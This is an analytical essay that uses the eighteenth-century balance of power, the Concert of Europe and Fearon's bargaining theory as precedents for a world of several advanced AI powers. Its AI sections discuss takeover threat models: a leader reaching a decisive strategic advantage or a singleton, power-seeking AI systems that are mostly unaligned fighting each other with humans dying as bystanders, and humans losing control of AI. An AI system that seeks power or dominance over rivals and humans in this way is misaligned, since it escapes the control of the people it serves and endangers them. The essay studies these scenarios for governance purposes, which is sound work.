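# Security orders without a hegemon as precedents for a world of many AI powers

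## What is a security order without a hegemon, and why compare AI with one?

A security order is the stable pattern of threats, agreements and habits by which states limit war among themselves. Some orders depend on a hegemon, a state strong enough to impose its terms on all the others in its system. Without one, powers of comparable strength have to hold one another in check, as the states of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe mostly did, and as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

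Some people who think about advanced AI hope for a similar order, a distributed AI world in which several states, companies or other actors hold comparable advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. How reasonable this hope is depends partly on how the older orders worked, and understanding them requires a few ideas from international relations.

### Anarchy, balancing and the security dilemma

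Scholars of international relations call the world of states anarchic, meaning that no authority above the states can police their agreements, not that it is chaotic. A government whose treaty partner cheats can rely only on its own strength and its allies, whereas a merchant cheated by a supplier can go to court.

A state that fears the strongest power can balance against it, which means arming or allying with others to stop it from dominating. The state can also join the stronger side in the hope of good treatment, or leave the fighting to others, so there is no guarantee that enough states will balance in time. The kingdoms of ancient China failed to stop the state of Qin from conquering them all, and the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great failed to stop Rome.

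Balancing also has a side effect, the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) made famous. Most of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judges Grey half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to their navy.

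Jervis argues that the security dilemma is more severe the more a state would lose if it trusted a rival that then took advantage. A country that can absorb a surprise attack can afford to wait and see, but one that a single attack would destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People now disagree in much the same way about the danger of falling behind in AI.

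The security dilemma explains how states content with the status quo can still end up arming against each other, but it explains much less when one of them wants what the other has. Gavin recalls with some surprise in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself argued the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### The hope that many AI powers will restrain one another

In AI governance, a theory of victory describes an end state in which the danger from AI stays negligible, and a plausible route to it. One candidate is a worldwide ban on AI beyond some level of capability. Another is a single, well-controlled AI system, or an agency that has one, with the power to enforce safety on everyone. A third is to push defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones and keep them there. The distributed AI world is closest to the third but requires slightly less, because its members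 can be vulnerable as long as any attempt at domination would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

Much of the appeal of a security order without a hegemon comes from distrust of the alternative, in which everything depends on one laboratory, government or AI system having good aims and keeping them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this in a draft paper with a thought experiment in which each new AI system able to plan and seek power has a ten percent chance of being aligned, that is, of having values that fit humanity's. If a single system defeats all others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of such systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect people to do better in the second case, partly because weak parties can still matter as members of a coalition, as small states do in diplomacy.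 The main danger they see is that the AI systems fight one another for a long time and humans die as bystanders.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers who use similar methods on similar data may produce systems that all fail in the same way, and then a hundred systems would be no safer than one. The argument also assumes that the aligned tenth holds enough power to matter and that the other nine tenths won't combine against it. Still, it supports the weaker point that when there are several powers, one bad actor does not automatically decide the outcome for everyone.

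Theories of victory also set a stricter standard than diplomatic history usually does. An order with a one percent annual risk of catastrophe has about a 63 percent chance of suffering one within a century, even though it might look like a great success after forty years.

### The view that one actor wins anyway

Many people in the field think a world of many AI powers would be a passing stage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects statements of this view under the name "dominance doctrine". On this view, progress speeds up once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, and whoever reaches that point first pulls further ahead each month. The leader then uses its better AI to build better weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate or defences that stop its missiles. Eventually it gains a decisive strategic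 advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and can shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express part of this as an inequality. A leader needs time *A* to prepare an attack. Its rival lags behind by time *L* and, once it has caught up, needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The leader wins if *A* is less than *L* + *D*. Suppose the rival is two months behind, an attack takes two months to prepare and a defence takes one. The leader wins even though its attack takes twice as long to prepare as the defence, because the rival needs three months to catch up and prepare.

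The chance that one actor wins depends heavily on the lag, the attack time and the defence time. When the authors treat these as uncertain, with an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, one actor is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance drops to about 0.3 percent. They argue provisionally that lags will probably be longer than attack times and that defences will probably take longer than attacks. Either condition is enough for the leader to win. Although both philosophers prefer a world of many AI powers, their argument gives reasons to expect that such a world will not last.

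In their simple model, the leader strikes as soon as it can, and an undefended victim loses power for good. The model omits retaliation, allies who come to the victim's aid, and deals struck before the attack. Earlier orders, when they held, depended on these things, which is the best reason to study them as precedents.

Amadori and colleagues describe two rivals to the dominance doctrine. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humans to lose control of very advanced AI whoever builds it, while adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the existing balance among states. The number of AI powers may matter little if the extinction doctrine is right, and the old precedents apply almost unchanged if the replacement doctrine is. The comparison is most useful if AI is powerful enough to threaten the order among states but its owners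 can still direct it.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off

Rivals can keep the peace without liking each other, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why. War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. They could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to whatever division of territory or influence a war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain why rivals sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

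Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 0.3, so both prefer a split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

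The range exists no matter how unequal the two sides are. If A's chance of winning is 0.95, the range runs from 0.85 to 1, so B can keep at most 0.15. B may well prefer that to a war it would almost surely lose, even though such a peace is close to surrender.

Fearon's result requires leaders who do not enjoy gambling and an issue that the parties can divide. Some issues look indivisible, such as which prince takes a throne. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could logically cause war but doubts that it matters much, since states can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) shows that a bargaining range exists even over indivisible issues. That leaves two reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal.

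One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. In the example, A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning. If B knows something about its own forces that A does not, and so puts its own chance at 0.65, then A demands at least 0.5 and B at least 0.55. These demands add up to more than 1, so no split satisfies both.

Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff estimated a 50 percent chance of winning if Japan attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces than Russia had on Japan's. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining in detail how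 Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. States with secret military uses for AI would face the same problem, since proving a capability often reveals how to counter it.

The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other's promise. They also cannot build trust through repeated dealings, because the one who is cheated dies.

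For example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No share meets both conditions, although both sides would still prefer some settlements to war if anyone could enforce them. This happens whenever the gain from going first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Fearon thinks real first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to rule out every settlement. More often they narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes bluffs and misjudgements more dangerous. An expected shift in power can cause the same problem, since a rising state cannot commit to keeping a deal once it is stronger.

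Fearon's account also adds to the security dilemma, in which mutual fear can drive an arms race. Fear alone does not explain why states fail to negotiate a way out, so something must also block a deal. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who gain from war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. He treats each state as a single, calculating actor, a description that may fit a private company or an AI system with its own goals better or worse than it fits a government.

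### Three meanings of "stable"

People who praise an order for its stability may have quite different achievements in mind:

- no war breaks out among the great powers;
- no single power comes to dominate the rest;
- every member survives.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, combine all of these in one definition, though they require only that most members survive. But the goals can conflict. A coalition may have to fight a great war to stop one power from dominating. Great powers may keep the peace among themselves by dividing up a small neighbour. A hegemon may end war altogether, and the bargaining example with odds of 0.95 shows how a state could give up nearly everything without fighting. Scholars disagree about how many great powers make for a stable world, with Deutsch and Singer favouring several and Kenneth Waltz favouring two. Part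 of the disagreement is over which of these outcomes to count as stability.

To be what its supporters hope for, a distributed AI world must have peace, no single dominant power, and the survival of its members. Peace under one AI power is the outcome those supporters want to avoid, and a war to prevent that outcome might kill a large part of the people it was meant to protect. Survival matters most to those with little AI of their own.

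### Why these three precedents

The European balance of power, the Concert of Europe and mutual nuclear deterrence are the usual examples. They are worth studying together because they relied on different means. Under the eighteenth-century balance, states shifted alliances against whoever grew too strong. In the Concert after 1815, the great powers consulted and settled major changes jointly. Under nuclear deterrence, each side could still destroy the other after being attacked first. Each order also broke down or came close to it, so the record includes failures as well as long periods of success.

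The fame of these precedents is not evidence that they fit AI, and it may even mislead, since people remember the systems that lasted and forget those that ended in conquest. A precedent applies only to the extent that AI shares the conditions that made it work, and most of those conditions bear on Fearon's two failures. If rivals cannot see how capable each other's systems are, the problem of private information gets worse. If AI favours the attacker, if a power that falls behind can no longer strike back, or if the lead changes hands within months, promises become harder to trust. The kind of actor matters for both problems, because European diplomats and nuclear planners dealt with a handful of governments, while the holders of advanced AI may also include companies and the AI systems themselves.

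## How did the eighteenth-century balance of power work?

The War of the Spanish Succession began in 1701, after Philip V, a grandson of Louis XIV of France, inherited the throne of Spain. France was already the strongest state in Europe, and its rivals feared that one king would eventually rule both countries and their colonies. Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic led a coalition to prevent this, and the treaties of Utrecht (1713) and Rastatt (1714) ended the war with a compromise. Philip kept Spain but lost his place in the French line of succession. Austria received the Spanish Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium), Naples, Milan and Sardinia. Britain gained Gibraltar, Minorca and the exclusive right to sell slaves in Spanish America for thirty years. France gave up colonies in North America but kept its lands in Europe.

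*Balance of power vs. perpetual peace paradigms of European order from Utrecht* (Ghervas, 2017) traces how the balance of power, a doctrine developed by English writers, became a legal principle in the Treaty of Utrecht. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French cleric, proposed a rival plan for perpetual peace in which Europe's rulers would form a permanent league and submit their disputes to it, but the rulers preferred to rely on armies and alliances.

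### Similar powers, loose alliances and territorial compensation

By the middle of the century there were five great powers: France, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia. Their armies were broadly similar in size. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, notes that the smallest, Prussia's, was about 60 percent as large as the French or the Russian, although quality varied a great deal. Professional armies were also very expensive. They typically took 40 to 50 percent of a government's spending in peacetime and could take 80 to 90 percent in war, so no great power could afford to fight several others for long.

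Rulers changed allies easily. Britain and France, which had led opposing sides in the War of the Spanish Succession, were allies from 1716 to 1731. Spain fought both of them soon after the Peace of Utrecht, allied with Austria in 1725 and later allied with France again. Rulers formed alliances for particular purposes and did not expect them to outlast a change in circumstances. Both threatened states and states planning an attack could therefore look almost anywhere for help.

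When one power gained territory, the others expected equivalent gains, a practice known as compensation. For example, three great powers might each have a strength of 10 and a weak neighbour a strength of 6. If one great power takes half of the neighbour, the ratio among the three becomes 13 to 10 to 10, and the other two have reason to fight. If each takes a third, the ratio is 12 to 12 to 12, so the balance among the three is unchanged, but the neighbour no longer exists. Compensation also encouraged rulers to seize land they had little use for, because they might need it to trade in a later negotiation.

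Britain usually opposed the strongest state on the Continent, which for most of the period was France. It relied largely on its navy and on subsidies to France's enemies. *The eighteenth century international system* (Sofka 2001) describes Britain's aim as keeping France from finding an ally and distracting Britain from its overseas trade. Britain had no interest in a balance outside Europe. One British merchant said that "our trade will only improve by the total extinction of theirs". A French minister could reasonably have argued that Britain was the power that most needed balancing.

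People could make such claims about the balance because nobody could check them. de Wilde (2019), in *Balance of Power*, points out that power has no objective measure. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, studies how diplomats used the phrase in arguments, and finds that supposed shifts in the balance depended more on how people used the phrase than on any assessment of strength. In 1744 an opponent of British policy complained that the balance of power was a pretext for war with France that had cost the nation more than 300 million, and that no member of the House of Commons had ever explained what it was.

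### The Diplomatic Revolution and the Seven Years' War

The best-known change of alliances began with a broken agreement over the Austrian succession. Charles VI, the ruler of Austria, had persuaded the other powers to accept that his daughter Maria Theresa would inherit all his lands. He died in October 1740, and by December Frederick II of Prussia had invaded Silesia, one of her richest provinces. France joined the attack, while Britain supported Austria. The Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle (1748) restored most of the captured territory, but Prussia kept Silesia. The treaty was so unpopular in Paris that "stupid as the peace" became a common expression. British and French forces were soon fighting again, this time in the Ohio Valley.

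Maria Theresa's minister, Kaunitz, concluded that Britain was the wrong ally for Austria. Britain wanted help against France, but Austria now cared more about Prussia, and Britain was not going to help it recover Silesia. Kaunitz therefore approached France, Austria's traditional enemy. Meanwhile the British king was worried about Hanover, his exposed German possession, and in January 1756 Britain signed an agreement with Prussia to protect it. This offended the French, since Prussia was supposed to be their ally, and in May they signed a defensive treaty with Austria. Russia also sided with Austria. Historians call this exchange of partners the Diplomatic Revolution because contemporaries had thought an alliance between Austria and France almost impossible.

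The underlying rivalries, between Britain and France and between Austria and Prussia, had not changed. Kaunitz wanted much more than Silesia and, according to Sofka, hoped to break up Prussia. Frederick expected an attack and struck first, invading Saxony in August 1756. For most of the next seven years, Prussia, the weakest of the great powers, fought the three strongest armies on the Continent.

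Prussia survived with the help of British money, poor coordination among its enemies, and luck. The Russian empress Elizabeth died in 1762, and her successor, who admired Frederick, took Russia out of the war. More than a million people had died by the time peace was made in 1763. Prussia kept Silesia, and Britain gained most of France's possessions in North America.

These alliances only partly fit the idea of balancing. Austria and Russia acted against a dangerous new power, and Britain supported Prussia to tie down French troops. But the coalition against Prussia was not directed at the strongest state, and its success would have removed one of the five great powers. Britain's victory provoked a response closer to textbook balancing. France rebuilt its navy and in 1778 joined the American colonists' war against Britain, despite a warning from its former finance minister, Turgot, about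 the state of the treasury. By then Britain had no major ally in Europe.

### The partitions of Poland

Poland was a large country with a weak government. Its nobles elected the king, and foreign powers interfered in the elections, sometimes with troops. In 1764 Russia and Prussia secured the throne for the candidate of Catherine II of Russia. She would have been content to leave Poland formally intact and control it indirectly.

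The first partition of Poland grew out of Russia's war with the Ottoman Empire. Catherine's victories in 1769 and 1770 alarmed Austria and Prussia. Neither wanted Russia to dominate the Balkans and the Black Sea, and neither was in a good position to fight another great war. In 1771 Frederick proposed that Russia take land in Poland instead, where Prussia could watch it, and that Prussia take some too. Catherine agreed because she did not want to fight the German powers and the Ottomans at the same time. Austria joined reluctantly, and in 1772 the three powers took about a third of Poland's territory.

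The first partition of Poland worked as compensation was meant to. It averted a war among three great powers and left none of them far ahead of the others. Poland lost territory, though it had not attacked anyone. Britain and France, the two powers that might have protected it, were each other's main rivals. In 1773 the French foreign minister proposed an alliance with Britain to restrain Russia. George III welcomed the idea at first, but his ministers rejected it.

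Polish reformers then tried to make their country harder to divide by adopting a constitution in 1791 that strengthened the government. Russia invaded the following year, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia took more land. Catherine remarked in 1794, "Who gains nothing, loses". In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left, and Poland did not become fully independent again until 1918.

The partition of Poland is a reason to doubt that small states would be safe in a distributed AI world. The powers that partitioned it were close to equal, watched one another carefully and took the balance seriously, but they were still able to agree to divide it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that weak parties will matter as members of coalitions. This depends on a great power wanting a weak party as an ally more than it wants a share of that party's land.

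### Did anyone intend the balance?

From the Peace of Utrecht in 1713 until the 1790s, no state came close to dominating Europe. Scholars have long disputed whether balancing was the reason. Statesmen certainly talked as though they were balancing, and they mentioned the balance of power approvingly in almost every important treaty after 1713.

The historian Edward Gulick thought European statesmen were sincere when they spoke of maintaining a balance of power. *Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955), the standard account of this view, describes balancing as a craft that statesmen knew and practised. They watched their neighbours, made and dropped alliances, demanded compensation and went to war if necessary to preserve a system of independent states. If Gulick is right, the order depended partly on its leaders' beliefs and on some restraint.

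Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a balance can form without any of this, even if every ruler wants to dominate the Continent. Firms that compete for profit drive prices down without intending to. In the same way, states that want only to survive under anarchy will arm and ally against threats, and balances will result. States that fail to do so may be conquered, and the rest learn from their example.

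Sofka argues that the great powers sought primacy and that balance was at most an unintended effect. Each tried to overturn the existing settlement at some point after 1713. Austria and Spain considered annexing parts of France in 1725, France supported risings in Scotland against the British government, and several powers drew up plans to divide Austria. Sofka thinks these schemes failed because governments could not pay for them. Their tax systems protected the nobility and clergy, and their soldiers fought for wages.

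This is strong evidence against Gulick's picture of restraint but weaker evidence against Waltz. States ran out of money partly because other states fought them, so lack of funds and balancing are hard to tell apart.

Paul Schroeder, a historian, attacked Waltz more directly in a 1994 article covering about three centuries of European politics. If Waltz were right, threatened states should usually balance. Schroeder found that they often did something else:

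- they hid, by declaring neutrality or otherwise trying to stay out of trouble;
- they joined the stronger side, for protection or a share of the spoils;
- they sought a settlement, such as a general agreement or a new set of rules, that would remove the problem altogether.

Schroeder concluded that Waltz's approach does not adequately explain how the European system worked, according to *History vs Neo-realism*, a reply to his article. Some critics of Waltz had allowed that his theory might suit an earlier, rougher age. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann reportedly called it a good theory for the seventeenth century. Schroeder also rejects that concession in *Not even for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries* (2012).

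Waltz's defenders can answer that he was explaining outcomes, so some states may hide or join the stronger side as long as enough others eventually resist. But the theory is then much less useful, because it no longer predicts whether anyone will help a threatened state. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar conclusion after reviewing four books on the subject, in the 2009 Duck of Minerva blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* He thinks the strong versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence, but a weak version might if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole. Statistical tests are needed to show how often states balance, because individual cases cannot.

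### Why the Utrecht settlement did not enforce itself

The balance did not prevent war, even if it prevented domination. Slantchev, using a count by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, gives 34 conflicts in Europe between 1715 and 1814, and the great powers fought one another in 20 of them. Territory was at stake in 23, and in eight a state was trying to undo an earlier settlement. The count includes the wars against Revolutionary and Napoleonic France, but the decades before 1792 were also violent.

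Slantchev's explanation is a version of Fearon's commitment problem. A settlement enforces itself if no state that could overturn it wants to, or if the states that would like to overturn it expect others to stop them. The second condition requires other states to have an interest in resisting and enough strength to make the attempt painful. Slantchev gives four reasons why the settlement of 1713–14 met neither condition.

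Eighteenth-century wars settled very little. Commanders avoided battles that might destroy armies they could not easily replace, and governments ran out of money before either side won outright. The loser could expect a better chance later, so it had little reason to treat the peace as final. Austria's refusal to accept the loss of Silesia was typical.

Geography made things worse. Austria's possessions were scattered from the Netherlands to Italy, which made them hard to defend and tempting to attack. Polish land separated Brandenburg, the core of Prussia, from East Prussia, so Prussia had a lasting reason to take it.

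Europe also had many small states, especially in Germany. They gave the great powers a constant supply of temporary allies and easy targets, which made diplomacy hard to follow or predict.

The last reason was compensation itself. Once rulers regarded provinces as something to exchange, no border had a permanent defender. A power that opposed a conquest might soon accept it in return for a province of its own. Slantchev concludes that some coalition of states could always undo any distribution of territory.

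Flexible alliances and compensation helped to stop any one power from dominating, because allies were always available and gains rarely went unmatched. But they also made promises to respect borders unreliable. Sofka credits limited means with stopping any one power from dominating Europe, but in Slantchev's account the same limits kept its wars inconclusive.

### How France broke the order

The French Revolution removed those limits for France alone. The country went to war with Austria and Prussia in 1792, and in August 1793 its government decreed the *levée en masse*, a mass conscription that made unmarried men between 18 and 25 liable for immediate service. Generals who could replace their losses from the whole population could seek battle more freely than commanders of expensive professional armies. The Revolution had also abolished the old tax privileges. Sofka argues that French aims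 changed little, and that Napoleon simply had resources earlier French rulers could not have imagined.

According to both Gulick and Waltz, Europe should have united against France. It did so very slowly. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed neutral for a decade, partly because it was busy dividing Poland. Spain changed sides and allied with France in 1796. Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia in 1805 while Prussia stood aside, and he crushed Prussia in 1806 without Austria intervening. Russia then allied with him in 1807. Austria fought him again in 1809 without Russia or Prussia, lost, and in 1810 its emperor married his daughter to Napoleon. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, Austrian and Prussian troops marched with him.

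These choices are strong examples of what Schroeder describes as hiding and joining the stronger side. They made sense, because a state that fought France early and alone was likely to lose territory or its army, while one that waited might get its enemies' land as a reward. Each government preferred that another face France first, so Napoleon could usually deal with his opponents one or two at a time.

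Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight France at once until after Napoleon's disaster in Russia. They defeated him at Leipzig in October 1813 and entered Paris in March 1814. He returned from exile in 1815 and lost for the last time at Waterloo. Waltz's supporters can fairly count this as a balance that formed in the end, but it took more than twenty years and a ruinous mistake by Napoleon. France's enemies needed that time to adopt some of its methods. Prussia, for example, rebuilt its army after 1806 and introduced its own form of mass conscription in 1813. If France had turned its early lead into permanent control within a year or two, the coalition of 1813 would not have formed.

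By 1814 Napoleon had also abolished most of the small German states that the great powers had coveted for a century, so the victors at Vienna were unusually free to redraw borders.

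## What did the Concert of Europe add after 1815?

The coalitions that fought France after 1792 kept collapsing because members made separate peaces. In March 1814, while Napoleon was still fighting, Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia signed the Treaty of Chaumont to prevent this. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to negotiate with France only alongside the others. They also agreed to remain allies for at least twenty years after the war, a commitment that *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) calls unprecedented in length.

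The Concert of Europe grew out of this wartime alliance. It consisted of a few treaties and the habit of meeting when trouble arose, and had no staff, charter or voting rules.

### The treaties of 1814 to 1818

The allies first made a fairly lenient peace with France, the First Treaty of Paris, in May 1814. In a secret clause, they reserved the right to decide the future balance of power in Europe. The details went to the Congress of Vienna, where the four allies nearly fell out. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France to resist these demands. Prussia gave way and accepted part of Saxony. The founders of the Concert were evidently still willing to balance against one another.

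The Vienna Final Act of June 1815 gathered the separate territorial agreements into one treaty, so every signatory had grounds to object if a ruler seized a province. Previously, such a seizure had broken an agreement with one neighbour.

The new map also put smaller states between the great powers. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, calls them intermediary bodies and thinks they may have mattered more than anything else in the settlement. Belgium and the Dutch provinces became one kingdom, as a barrier against France. Switzerland became neutral. The German states formed a confederation that Austria and Prussia had to lead together, which made their old rivalry manageable for almost half a century. These intermediary bodies made it harder for the great powers to fight and gave them something to manage in common. Schroeder also stresses that the other powers accepted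 Britain's refusal to discuss maritime law and let it settle colonial questions on its own terms. In the following decades, overseas quarrels like the Ohio Valley dispute that had helped start the Seven Years' War seldom spread to Europe.

Napoleon's return in 1815 led to a harsher second peace and to the Quadruple Alliance of November 1815, in which the four victors renewed their pledge and agreed to meet "at fixed periods" to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. Meanwhile, a conference of allied ministers in Paris supervised the occupation of France, according to *The legacy of the wars for the international system*. At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the allies agreed to withdraw their troops and admitted France to their meetings, but secretly renewed the Quadruple Alliance as a precaution against France.

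After 1822, the powers stopped holding regular congresses of monarchs and foreign ministers and instead called conferences of ambassadors as problems arose. Lascurettes lists 26 congresses and conferences between 1814 and 1913.

### Four principles, one of them disputed

Lascurettes finds four principles in these treaties:

- the great powers have a special status, with the right and duty to manage Europe's affairs;
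- nobody changes the territorial settlement without the great powers' joint consent, or at least without consulting them;
- the great powers meet to resolve disputes;
- conservative, non-revolutionary governments have the best claim to recognition and protection.

He considers joint consent the most important of these. It directly opposed the eighteenth-century practice of compensation.

The preference for conservative governments is harder to find in the treaties, and the powers soon disagreed about it. When revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia declared at the Congress of Troppau that they could use force to bring a revolutionary state back into line. Castlereagh, the British Foreign Secretary, accepted that a state might intervene against a revolution that threatened it, but rejected any general right to intervene. Although neither side persuaded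 the other, they continued to cooperate on other matters. Lascurettes thinks the Concert's looseness made this possible, since a formal veto would have halted it by 1820.

### The Belgian question, 1830–1839

The most serious test of joint consent came in the kingdom that the victors had created as a barrier against France. Belgians outnumbered the Dutch but had only half the seats in parliament, and they had to help pay a large Dutch debt. Most were Catholic, but their king, William I, was Protestant. In July 1830 a revolution in Paris put Louis-Philippe on the French throne. Riots followed in Brussels in August, and in October Belgian leaders declared independence.

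William asked the other powers for help. Tsar Nicholas I wanted to intervene, and Prussia had troops nearby. France warned that it would send troops into Belgium if Prussia did. The Prussian king decided to wait for Britain's approval. At the end of November, the Poles rebelled against Russia, and the Tsar needed his army at home.

By this time ambassadors of the five great powers were meeting in London. They called for an armistice, and in December they accepted that Belgium would separate from the Netherlands. In January 1831 they proposed borders, declared that Belgium would be permanently neutral and promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence there.

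France tested the others' commitment to this. Its envoy, Talleyrand, asked for land along the border and was refused. In February the Belgian congress elected a son of the French king, Louis-Philippe, as their king, which would have brought Belgium under French influence. Britain was prepared to go to war over this, and Louis-Philippe declined the throne on his son's behalf. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince and widower of a British princess, who later married a daughter of Louis-Philippe.

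William rejected the terms and invaded in August 1831. He defeated the Belgians within days, but withdrew when a French army came to their aid. The French were slow to leave. Palmerston, by now the British Foreign Secretary, told his ambassador in Paris that they must go or there would be a general war. The French had left by the end of September.

In October the conference offered new terms that were better for the Dutch. Belgium accepted them but William did not, so in late 1832 Britain and France used force. The British navy blockaded the Dutch coast while the French army besieged a Dutch garrison in Antwerp. Austria, Prussia and Russia refused to take part but did not interfere. The garrison surrendered in December, and the French handed the fortress to Belgium and went home.

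William held out until 1838, when keeping his army ready had become too expensive. The Belgians then objected because the terms required them to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg they had governed for years. The powers insisted, and both sides signed in April 1839. The five great powers guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality, which lasted until 1914.

The 1839 settlement on Belgium took nearly nine years, a blockade, a siege and several threats of war, but no great power fought another or gained any land. Eighteenth-century rulers would probably have tried to divide the country.

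### Why did the powers cooperate?

Slantchev thinks the territorial settlement is the main explanation. In his view, governments wanted much the same things as before, but the bargain at Vienna gave each power a share of territory that roughly matched its military strength. The strongest powers were satisfied, and any power that tried to take more would harm enough of the others to meet resistance.

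Suppose Belgium is worth 3 to France, and Britain would lose 4 if France took it. Each side loses 2 by going to war, and Britain has a 0.75 chance of reversing the conquest. Britain loses 4 if it does nothing and expects to lose 3 if it fights (2 plus a quarter of 4), so it would fight. France would then expect to lose 1.25 (a quarter of 3, minus 2), so it leaves Belgium alone. Now suppose France offers Britain a colony worth 2 to both of them. Accepting cuts Britain's net loss to 2, which is better than fighting, so France takes Belgium and still gains 1. Compensation makes the threat to resist less credible, which is why the powers' promise to take nothing for themselves mattered so much in London.

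The Belgian case largely supports Slantchev. He expects states to probe one another's commitments, and France did so repeatedly until Britain threatened war. He also expects the settlement to absorb changes that leave the main incentives intact, and Belgium's separation was such a change. But the incentives were not quite enough to keep the peace on their own. Russia and Prussia also had reasons to defend the 1815 borders. If the Polish revolt had not kept the Tsar busy at the crucial time, he might have marched to enforce the settlement and started the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

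Jervis argued in 1985 that concerts arise after large wars against a would-be hegemon. Such a war weakens two assumptions behind the ordinary balance of power, that any state is an acceptable ally and that war is a normal tool of policy. The victors have learned to work together, fear the defeated state, and dread another war. He counts three concerts, in 1815–1854, 1919–1920 and 1945–1946. The last two were very short, so a great war clearly does not guarantee a lasting concert. In 1830 the old alliance still had some influence, since Prussia consulted London before acting. But France, the alliance's original target, sat at the conference and supplied the army that enforced its decisions, so a common enemy cannot explain much of the cooperation by then.

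Jennifer Mitzen, a political scientist, puts more weight on the meetings themselves. In *Power in Concert* (2013) she argues that the powers made a joint commitment to manage Europe, and that discussing crises face to face pushed them to give reasons the others could accept. Lascurettes reports her point that the leaders of 1815 added consultation to the treaty because they did not trust the new map to keep the peace. The London conference fits her argument quite well. The three eastern monarchies joined in recognising a rebel state they disliked, which left them in a poor position to fight for William. But discussion did not persuade William. He lost Antwerp to a French siege, and the expense of his army eventually made him sign.

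Another common explanation is that monarchs kept the peace because they feared revolution. If they had acted on that fear alone, the eastern powers would probably have helped William put down the Belgians. The fear may still have helped indirectly, by making them reluctant to start a war that could set off revolts at home. Schroeder doubts that conservative solidarity was the main cause. The revolutions of 1848 destroyed most of that solidarity, yet no two great powers went to war with each other until the Crimean War.

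Sceptics think the Concert changed little. Korina Kagan examined the crises over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and concluded that the great powers pursued their own interests much as before. Lindley reports that she argues this finding removes the strongest evidence for security institutions, since many people regard the Concert as the best example of a successful one. Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, is more moderate. He studied four crises between 1814 and 1840 and found that the balance of power restrained Russia, Prussia and France, but that all three also restrained themselves. Russia passed up a chance to bid for hegemony in 1815 and another to topple the Ottoman Empire in 1829.

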